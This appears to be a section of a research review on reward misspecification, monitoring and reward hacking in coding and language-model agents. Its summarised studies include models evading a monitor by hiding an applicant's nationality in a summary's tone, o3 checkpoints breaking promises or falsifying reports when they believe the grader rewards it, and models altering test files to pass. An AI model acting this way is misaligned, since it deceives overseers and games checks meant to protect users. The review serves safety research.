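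Suppose the agent can ship up to 30 features, each worth 1 point and each adding 4 ms. The owners want 25 of them, which would use exactly 100 ms. A weighted sum subtracts a fixed penalty for each millisecond. If the penalty is below 0.25 points, every feature raises the total, so the agent scores highest by shipping all 30. If the penalty is above 0.25, the agent scores highest by shipping none. At exactly 0.25, every number of features gets the same score, so no penalty makes 25 the best number.

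If some features were worth more than others, a well-chosen penalty for added delay could let in the most valuable ones and keep the total delay near 100 ms. But to set that penalty, the owners would need to know in advance roughly how much each feature was worth and how much delay it would add.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every policy correctly, which is a demanding standard. They require this because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. A weaker standard would require only that the desired policy be optimal, and they point out that some Markov reward achieves this for any single deterministic policy. Owners who knew exactly what the agent should do in every situation could simply reward that.

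They also consider *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does. For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly, but a designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to construct it. Except in trivial cases, no single reward works in all environments. The shop owners' wish for code that will be easy to modify next year is similar, since it covers modifications that might never be requested.

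### Changes that are harmless only on their own

Suppose the shop gives each order a long random number. One change lets anyone who types in an order number see that order, so that customers need not log in. Another change prints the order number next to each product review, as proof of purchase. With only the first change, a stranger would have to guess a number to see an order. If the shop made only the second, the numbers would be public but wouldn't give access to anything. With both changes, anyone can use the number next to a review to look up the reviewer's home address.

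*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general statement about such cases. The model has a list of capabilities and a list of rules by which some capabilities produce others. A rule may require several capabilities at once. A set of capabilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules to it never produces a forbidden capability.

The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe set when combined. The proof needs only three capabilities, u, v and f, and one rule, that u and v together produce f. If f is forbidden, u and v are each safe alone, because neither produces anything without the other, but the set containing both is unsafe. This could not happen if every rule required just one capability, because anything that followed from the combined set would already follow from one of the two original sets.

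Spera calls this counterexample intentionally minimal and acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain more access. The theorem shows that checking components separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe, but it does not establish how often real components combine unsafely.

Spera also claims that better component design cannot fix the problem, which is more than the theorem proves. The owners could ban order numbers from all public pages. That would be safe, but like a quota, it would reject something harmless, in this case the review feature in a shop that still requires customers to log in.

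Adding up task scores makes the problem worse. Suppose the score is 0 if the agent makes neither change. If the owners prefer either change alone to no change, each change must have a positive score. The total for both changes is then higher than for either one alone, so the combination that exposes the addresses ranks first.

### Requirements on sets of runs

Computer scientists use the term *hyperproperties* for requirements that cannot be decided by checking runs one at a time (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009, *Hyperproperties*). A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. A *trace property* is a requirement that each run meets or breaks by itself, such as never writing to the network after reading a file. Formally, a *trace* is the sequence of states in one run of a program, a trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets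 of traces.

One of their examples is response time. "The mean response time in each run is under 1 second" is a trace property, but "the mean over all runs is under 1 second" is not. Consider a run with a single request that takes 1.4 seconds. If the system's only other run has one request that takes 0.5 seconds, the mean is 0.95 and the system meets the requirement. If the other request takes 1.3 seconds, the system fails. A check that receives only the first run must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

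Another example, from computer security, is *noninterference*. It requires that commands from users with access to secrets have no effect on what users without that access observe. Checking this requires comparing a run with what would have happened without those commands.

Whether a requirement is a hyperproperty depends on where one run ends and the next begins. If the shop's agent builds each page in a fresh session with its own trace, the requirement that date formats match across pages is a hyperproperty. If one trace covers the whole year, the same requirement is an ordinary trace property, because any mismatch appears within that trace. When developers divide a year's work into separately graded tasks, they therefore make some requirements impossible to check without comparing several traces.

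The number of tasks that a grader must examine together depends on the objective. Two pages are enough to prove that the date formats don't match. When each change adds 4 ms, it takes 26 changes to prove that the page has broken its 100 ms limit. If the objective is a mean over an unlimited number of runs, no finite number of runs can prove a violation, because enough fast runs later could always bring the mean back down.

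*HypRL* (2025) uses hyperproperties as training objectives for reinforcement learning, and *HyPOLE* (2026) extends the approach to several agents that each observe only part of their environment.

### Giving the grader a memory

These proofs no longer apply if the grader receives a record of earlier work. For the date format, the record only needs to show whether the shop has no dates yet, puts the day first, or puts the month first. The grader can then give the first page 1 point for either order and the second page 1 point only if it matches the first. AA and BB now score 2, while AB and BA score 1.

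In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) developed a general method for such rewards. A *reward machine* has a finite number of memory states and moves between them when particular events occur. The reward depends on both the current memory state and what the agent does. In one example, an agent earns a reward for reaching an office only if it has already picked up coffee and has not broken any decorations on the way.

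This reward depends on history, but it becomes Markov again if the environment's state includes the memory. The agent also needs access to the memory. An agent that cannot find out which date order the first page uses cannot learn to match it.

The memory enlarges the problem because every state of the environment can occur with every state of the memory. Tracking the delay in whole milliseconds takes 102 memory states, one for each value from 0 to 100 and one for anything higher. Adding five conventions with three possibilities each brings the number to 102 × 3⁵, or 24,786. A program can store the memory as six small numbers, so the problem is less serious than the count suggests.

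The number of cases to distinguish grows much faster if the reward may depend on anything in the past. With only two options per task, 200 tasks have about 10⁶⁰ possible histories. Abel and colleagues doubt for this reason that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A reward machine avoids this growth by storing only a few things about the past. It cannot count without an upper bound, but a fixed budget does not require unbounded counting. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes related work that adds a running total to the state, so that an agent can aim to keep the total within a given range.

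A memory is useful only if it contains the right facts, which someone has to choose in advance. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested several monitors on an agent that performed simulated office and programming tasks. Reading a confidential file and sending an email might each be reasonable, but doing both could leak data. Of the 72 test runs, 38 contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 34) |
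|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each step alone | 20 | 13 |
| The same, with the three most recent actions | 22 | 16 |
| Program that keeps a short summary of the run | 36 | 4 |

The summary contained the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Showing the language model the latest three actions helped little, perhaps because the important step often came earlier.

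But the comparison favours the program, because Dhodapkar and Pishori used the same three facts to decide which runs counted as violations. They also labelled runs without considering the content of the emails, so a run could count as a leak even if the agent had removed everything confidential.

Checking a longer record also takes time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers approved 55 percent of an agent's unsafe actions when they saw only a short description of the next step. When they also had the user's instructions and a full log, they approved 32.5 percent, but their median time per decision rose from 16 to 39 seconds.

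## Training experiments with outcome-only rewards

Only experiments can show whether training actually finds a change that raises a local reward and lowers the global objective.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) compared agents trained with and without a penalty for breaking rules that don't affect whether a task succeeds. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls for customers. The assistant should not call outside business hours or keep calling someone who doesn't answer, but a billing dispute counts as resolved even if the assistant breaks these rules.

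### Why success alone does not teach such a rule

GRPO and other group-relative methods score each attempt by how far its reward is from its group's average. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model therefore learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail, which often happens early in training on hard tasks, or all succeed, which often happens late in training.

A group with both successes and failures produces credit, but an attempt's credit need not reflect whether it followed the rule. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of eight attempts, and each success gets a credit of +1 and each failure −1. If two of the successes and two of the failures broke the rule, the credits of the rule-breaking attempts add up to zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages violations. But if breaking the rule saves time, three of the successes and only one of the failures might involve it. The rule-breaking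 attempts then have a total credit of +2 and the others −2, so training makes violations more likely. Li and Shi argue that such shortcuts often raise the apparent success rate.

Their remedy is to score the path as well as the result. Let O be the outcome, Φ a score for how the agent went about the task, and β the weight on that score. The reward is R = O + βΦ, and its variance within a group is

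Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all the attempts fail or all succeed, O is the same for each, so only the middle term can distinguish them. For example, if all eight attempts fail but four also delete a file they should have kept, a penalty for deletion gives those four a lower reward than the other four.

A program checks each action against fixed rules. It subtracts points for a violation and adds points when the agent does something the rules require, such as looking up a record before changing it. The training algorithm applies these points to the action that earned them, and scales them separately from the outcome reward so that neither outweighs the other.

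### Fewer violations with a penalty

Li and Shi first trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required agents to check a precondition before acting, read something before changing it, and not repeat a request straight after a refusal. Agents that received only the outcome reward learned to solve the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. When penalties for breaking rules were added, almost all attempts were free of violations and the success rate stayed high. The result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

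This result is weaker evidence for the incentive claim than it may seem. The share of clean episodes was already near zero when training began, so the experiment shows that the outcome reward left a bad habit in place, but not that it created the habit or made it worse.

Li and Shi then ran experiments on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent types real commands into a computer. Here a violation is a destructive command, such as one that deletes a whole directory or drops a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

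| Average over five runs | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Success rate | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The drop in violations is large compared with the variation between runs, and the agent did not achieve it by doing less. The success rates are harder to interpret. Both are close to zero, and they varied between runs by 6 to 8 percentage points (one standard deviation), so a real loss of several points could easily go undetected in five runs. Because the agent rarely succeeded to begin with, its success rate also had little room to fall. Li and Shi expect the benefit to hold for more capable models, but say they have not tested this.

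In a software repair experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially none of the bugs it worked on, so the outcome reward gave it nothing to learn from. It took about 1.5 productive actions per episode at both the start and end of training. With a score for its intermediate steps, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Some of the increase was built in, because the score rewarded running tests and making edits. The agent also worked more carefully, with less penalised behaviour such as repeating a command that had just failed, but it still fixed almost no bugs.

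### The inaction trap

An agent trained only with a penalty learns to do nothing. Suppose the agent commits v violations on average when it acts and loses λ points for each. Acting then earns −λv on average, while doing nothing earns 0, the highest possible score. If success adds 1 point and the agent succeeds with probability p, acting earns p − λv on average. Only p gives the agent a reason to act, and p may be tiny on hard tasks.

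Li and Shi produced what they call the *inaction trap* in a 30-billion-parameter model that was learning to prove theorems. They penalised each faulty step and gave no reward for a finished proof, and the success rate collapsed to almost zero in all three runs. When they added credit for progress, one run recovered completely, but the other two still collapsed.

They draw four design rules from their experiments. The outcome reward has to remain the agent's main reason to act. A penalty should apply to a specific action that a program can recognise, never to a lack of progress, since an agent could avoid that penalty by taking no steps. Each penalty needs a matching credit for the compliant action, so that the agent has something to do instead. The compliant action must be one that the agent tries during training and cannot easily fake.

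Rewards can reinforce an action only if the agent tries it. In one task, writing to a protected file silently had no effect unless the agent had first read an access-control file and requested permission. The model never did this on its own, so every method that relied on rewards alone failed. One scripted demonstration was enough for the agent to succeed on every new example.

Faking is a problem when another model does the judging. Li and Shi had a 1.7-billion-parameter model judge its own conduct. It caught every violation, and only about 6 percent of its accusations were false. But when its judgments were used as the training reward, the agent ended up with 0.94 violations per episode and no successes. With a fixed program supplying the reward instead, violations fell to 0.38 per episode and the success rate rose to 33 percent. That success rate is an average over runs that varied widely.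 Its standard deviation was 47 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce.

Some requirements can't be reduced to checkable actions. On a simulated airline service desk, an agent trained with general rules such as "confirm before calling" learned to avoid risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy did not have this effect, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which of several permitted changes the customer wanted.

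These rules all apply within a single task, so any lesson for constraints that span tasks is an inference. The checking program evaluates an action using the state before it. If the shop's owners included the page's accumulated delay in that state, the program could penalise a change that pushes the total over the limit. But all eight attempts at a task start from the same total. While that total is far below the limit, no attempt is penalised, and once it reaches the limit, every attempt that adds 4 milliseconds gets the same penalty. In both cases the attempts get the same score, so the agent learns nothing about delay. A penalty for every millisecond added would separate slow solutions from fast ones throughout the year, although the owners would have to guess the right size for it in advance.

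### Foresight from an overseer

Li and Shi's penalties work only if someone can identify the bad action beforehand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans that an overseer might not recognise as bad. It focuses on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the later rewards that it makes possible. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for successive steps up to step T, the quantity that training increases at step i is

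rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it is

rᵢ + aᵢ

Here aᵢ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be for the rest of the work, made without checking how things turned out. In a blog post also called *MONA* for short, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the difference as foresight through the reward instead of through optimisation.

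Although narrow rewards are the source of the trouble, rewarding one task at a time can also be a safeguard, because it removes the incentive to spoil one task for the sake of reward on another. Suppose the shop's agent writes tests in March that will grade its own work in June. If training rewards both months together, the agent gains by writing weak tests, whereas an agent rewarded for March alone has no such motive. Separate rewards also remove the incentive to do one task well for the sake of the next, and the overseer's approval is meant to restore that incentive.

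Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test much like the March example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on the good tests, although both versions received the same scores for each step. The researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

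In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it after seeing only the summary. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an honest model, which ignored nationality, could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

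The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with the same income and expenses. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

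MONA depends on the overseer not basing approval on outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking whether its decision was right. The model being trained soon learned to slip the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned.

### What the method gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA learns the best policy if the overseer's approval equals the true future value of each step under that policy. Real overseers can't predict future value that accurately, so the agent misses good plans that they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer would probably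 have disapproved of it.

The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a function that listed the expected answer to each test. Longer hacks can still occur under the method too, since each step of one might look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them.

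A reader of the blog post objected that an agent trained on approval would learn to impress its judges and become useless for real work. Shah replied that an overseer who wrongly approved of one click on a restaurant's website could approve of going back at the next step, so the agent might be inefficient but not useless. He also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. That would help with a wrong click, but not with the shop's loading time, because no single result looks wrong. In that case, the overseer would need to know the running total and roughly how many changes were still to come.

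### Rewarding a longer stretch of work

An alternative to approval is to lengthen the horizon, the stretch of work over which the agent collects reward. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in a small grid game. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But each box is worth a point, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can then push in both for two points. When the agent optimised one step at a time with good approval, it pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. But when the approval was very inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

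Looking further ahead doesn't reliably get an agent more reward. In a three-step example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path worth 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the path worth −91.

In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) simulated a bricklayer's working life from age 16 to 65, with a small program in place of the worker. Each year the program divided its time among seven activities and chose how hard to work. The best-paid activity also did the most damage to the knees. The career ended early if that activity took up less than 15 percent of the time over five years, because the worker would no longer count as a bricklayer.

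Maass and Janzen assess separately whether the program completes the career and whether it works sensibly when it does, because a single total score would mix the two. With ordinary training, careers ended at an average age of 27.8 because the program spent too little time on the main activity, not because the knees failed. The program had no access to how it had divided its time in earlier years, so it could not determine how close it was to the limit.

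The researchers then trained the program on simulated careers that continued past this limit, with a penalty for each year below the 15 percent share. This made the results worse, and careers under the real rules ended at age 24.7 on average. In half of the 20 runs, the career ended at 21, the earliest age at which the rule could apply. The penalty was too weak to keep the program in its main activity. When the researchers fixed the division of time and let the program choose only its effort, every career lasted to 65, with or without the extended simulations.

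The program completed the career, but in eight of ten runs it worked at full effort from the start and slowed down only as its joints deteriorated. It retired with a joint health of 0.52, where 1 is healthy, compared with 0.79 under a reference plan that Maass and Janzen calculated by working backwards from retirement. The gap of 0.27 was the same whether the training careers lasted 13, 20, 30 or 49 years.

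Maass and Janzen attribute this pattern to the program settling on a strategy too early. At the start of a career there is no damage, so hard work is rewarded immediately and the harm comes much later. All eight runs settled on maximum effort for the first year within about the first 1 percent of training. Starting the program with a bias towards low effort helped only a little, with four of ten runs escaping the pattern instead of two. Maass and Janzen also prove, for a simpler model with two levels of effort, that the first training update favours hard work on average if the horizon is short enough.

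Joint health is only a stand-in for the value of the career, and one run reached retirement with joint health of 0.85, higher than under the supposedly optimal plan, so the gap does not measure precisely how much reward the program lost. A second simulation, of a basketball player's 20 seasons, used the same underlying simulator and gave a smaller gap of 0.15, and only four of its ten runs followed the main pattern. Still, these programs had a reward that covered the whole career and failed to learn from it. For the shop's owners, a reward for the entire year would correct the misspecification but would not ensure that the agent learns to look after the code.

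### Visible rewards and hidden scores

Language models can fail in the same way in much simpler environments. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, into text. Several of the games have a visible reward, which the agent can learn from, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. One game, Boat Race, is a miniature version of the CoastRunners problem. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect them by stepping back and forth over the same tile.

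Çağatan and Zhao tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after training, the comparison needed to test the incentive claim. Before training, all the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training on the visible reward with GRPO, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 in Boat Race, but their hidden score ended near zero, compared with roughly 50 for steady laps. They had learned to move back and forth on one tile.

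Several standard fixes failed. Çağatan and Zhao gave credit for individual steps in two of the games, Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation. In Absent Supervisor, they also urged the model to explore and showed it more of its own past moves. In all four training games, they rewarded more varied output, but a small bonus had no effect on the exploits and a large one made the models incoherent. The researchers conclude that the models are good enough to find a rewarding habit at once, and so never discover the better strategy.

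The reward may explain more than they acknowledge. A much larger model, tested without any training on the game, completed laps almost perfectly but earned a visible reward of only 24. If the shuttle earns 22, a model that discovered both would gain little by switching to laps. In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more visible reward, so more exploration would only help the agent find it. These failures come from the reward as well as from exploration.

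An agent can also improve during training while the gap between the two measures grows. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and about 25 on the hidden score, both well above where it had started. The hidden score, which is the designers' standard, rose by less than the visible reward. This result supports the concealment claim more clearly than the incentive claim.

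Çağatan and Zhao withheld the aim of each game from the models. When they added one sentence telling one large model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the best model achieved with no instructions. People who deploy agents usually state what they want, so experiments that leave it out probably overstate the problem.

Small models and toy tasks are useful because researchers can train the same model many times, change one thing, and know exactly what the right behaviour was. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists and rule out explanations, but they are a poor guide to how often it operates in large agents. Size could change the result in either direction, since a stronger model may find a safe route that a small one never tries, or an exploit that a small one could not carry out. Also, no agent in the language-model experiments above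 starts from work it did in an earlier task, whereas the shop's agent does so every week.

### Learning to please the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a much larger model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a long reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, so these versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

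*Reward-seeking* here means the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect this when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model trying to satisfy either one would behave the same way. Telling the model that the two differ does not work well either, since it may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

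Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what OpenAI's automatic grader rewards and what the company's leadership prefers. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the leadership insists on honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but not how an AI model behaves, so the model had no example to imitate.

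Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Share of runs with a broken promise | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The difference the belief made grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

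A version of a model from late in training might simply absorb documents better, whatever their subject. To check this, the researchers used harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly chose the grader's preference over each of the others' as training went on, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Preferences changed comparatively little in the pairs without the grader.

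The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a reward for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by altering the test files. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

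Højmark and colleagues caution that their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. They had no second run with a different reward, so they cannot say which feature of the training caused the increase. The late version of o3 was the most honest of all when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If the shop's agent had learned the same tendency, adding loading time to its grade could work very well, but only asking it to keep the page fast might achieve little once it concluded that nobody was grading speed.

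## Benchmarks in which agents build on their own earlier code

Like the Qwen Team's training pipeline, most coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, start every task from code that human developers wrote. They therefore cannot measure how much harder an agent's solution to one task makes the next. Suppose one agent passed the March discount task by adding a general table of discounts, and another by writing the customer's name into the checkout code. Both would start the June task from the developers' version of the shop's code, so the second agent's June score would be no lower, even if building on its March code would have made the June task impossible.

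If a benchmark carries the agent's code forward and scores fall from task to task, the cause may be the inherited code or harder later tasks. Telling these causes apart requires running the same later task from two starting points. Each benchmark below either carries the agent's code forward or makes this comparison. None of them trains an agent, so their results are relevant to the concealment claim but not the incentive claim.

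### Building a program in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with 196 stages, or *checkpoints*, in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

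The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design. Each checkpoint starts in a fresh container, and only the code carries over, not the earlier conversation. The agent never has access to the tests, which cover the new features and everything from earlier checkpoints.

A checkpoint passes *strictly* if the program passes all these tests. It passes *in isolation* if the program passes the current checkpoint's own tests, so the isolated rate is a form of per-task grading. For the core rate, the program needs to pass only the tests of behaviour that the instructions explicitly state or show. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, keeps a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* with results for newer models.

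| Best rate by any model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 15 models | 14.8% (GPT 5.5) | 28.1% (GPT 5.5) | 67.3% (Opus 4.6) |
| Leaderboard, November 2026 | 16.3% (GPT 6 Astra) | 32.1% (GPT 5.6 Sol) | 74.0% (Opus 5.5) |

The best strict rate has risen from 29 to 32 out of 196 checkpoints. In the original paper, no agent passed every test for any problem. The strict standard is severe because the hidden tests include edge cases that the agent has to infer. The core rates are much higher.

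GPT 5.5 passed 55 checkpoints in isolation but only 29 strictly. In the other 26, the new feature worked but a test from an earlier checkpoint failed. A grader that ran only the new tests would have recorded these as successes. The totals don't show whether the agent broke the old feature at that checkpoint or had never got it to work.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and every loop. Each function has a mass:

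mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the shop's checkout code has two small functions, each with complexity 4 and 16 lines, and a larger one with complexity 9 and 25 lines. Their masses are 16, 16 and 45. No function exceeds the complexity limit of 10, so erosion is 0. The agent then adds a few special cases to the large function, which brings it to complexity 12 and 36 lines. Its mass rises to 72, and erosion to 72/104, or 0.69. Splitting that function into two of complexity 6 would bring erosion back to 0. In a small program, a minor edit can change the measure a lot.

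*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If 20 lines out of 100 match a pattern, 15 are duplicates and 5 are both, verbosity is 0.30.

Erosion increased in 77% of the trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function written by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, where one shared helper would have been enough.

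The standard prompt stated that agents needed to deliver only a complete solution to the specification, so these figures describe what agents do when nobody asks for maintainable code.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Per step, the agents' erosion grew about five times as fast and their verbosity nearly seven times as fast. But the steps are not equivalent, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large one. The researchers also sampled at most 30 commits from each project's history, so many changes could lie between two samples. Human code also gets worse fairly often, and agents' code differs more in how much it worsens than in whether it gets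 worse. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects with enough history to judge, compared with 75.5% for the agents, and erosion rose in 53% of those human projects.

On the leaderboard, erosion for models released since the paper ranges from 0.47 to 0.79, so it has not clearly improved. Verbosity looks better, at 0.16 to 0.39, but these figures are doubtful because verbosity includes every line that matches a wasteful pattern, and the leaderboard's separate column for such lines has values above 0.8 for the same programs.

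### Asking for better code

Telling the agent to write clean code helps from the start. With a prompt that warned against oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless defensive checks, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4 and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex. The abstract of *SlopCodeBench* reports an improvement of up to a third, which understates these results.

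The code still deteriorated from that better starting level, by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average, much as before. GPT 5.4 was an exception, with code that improved over the run under this prompt. The strict pass rate dropped by an average of 2.4 points, mostly because GPT 5.5's fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Repeated measurement works far better than one instruction at the start. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had a program check the agent's code after every turn that changed it and list any changed function with complexity above 6. A control group got the same general instructions at the same moments, but no measurements. On SlopCodeBench, erosion in the control group was between 0.43 and 0.70 for three of the four models. With the list, average erosion was at most 0.022 at every checkpoint.

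Part of this gain came from splitting long functions into smaller ones. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions in both groups back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18% of the difference remained for those three models. Total branching fell by 14 to 21%, so the agents also simplified the logic somewhat. A metric that an agent can satisfy by splitting functions is a weak measure of how easy code is to change, and it would be weaker still as a training reward.

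### Whether erosion harms the next task

Removing erosion did not raise the pass rate at the last checkpoint, although it should have if erosion made later work harder. With feedback on both complexity and test coverage, the rate changed by −1.7 points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). Chapados and colleagues think the sequences are too short for good structure to help.

Orlanski and colleagues' own data support the same conclusion. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). Program length correlated more strongly with both pass rate (−0.212) and cost (0.502). *SlopCodeBench* also reports that the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. That fall could reflect harder requirements, and checking this would require running the same checkpoints from a different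 starting point.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Over 33 tasks, cleaner code made no difference to whether agents finished, but it reduced their footprint while working. So erosion is measurable, but there is little sign that over a handful of tasks it stops an agent from completing the next one. These experiments did not include human maintainers, who might fare differently.

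### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark that isolates the effect of inherited code. It has 100 sequences of three tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once building on the developers' earlier changes and once building on its own. The instructions, model, time limits and hidden tests are the same both times, and every task begins in a new session.

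The researchers first replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that the tests from earlier tasks kept passing, apart from a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is responsible.

Five coding systems, each with two language models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was +1.8 points, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

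When Pan and colleagues also required all earlier tests to pass, the loss grew to 14.0 points. They then split the pairs by the state of the agent's starting code. An *inherited test failure* is a test from an earlier task that already fails when the later task begins.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
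|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests, new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The loss is concentrated where the agent inherited a failure. Agents almost never repaired these failures, which is unsurprising because nobody asked them to and they had no access to the tests. The last row shows no disadvantage. The difference there is +2.7, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so any loss is probably small.

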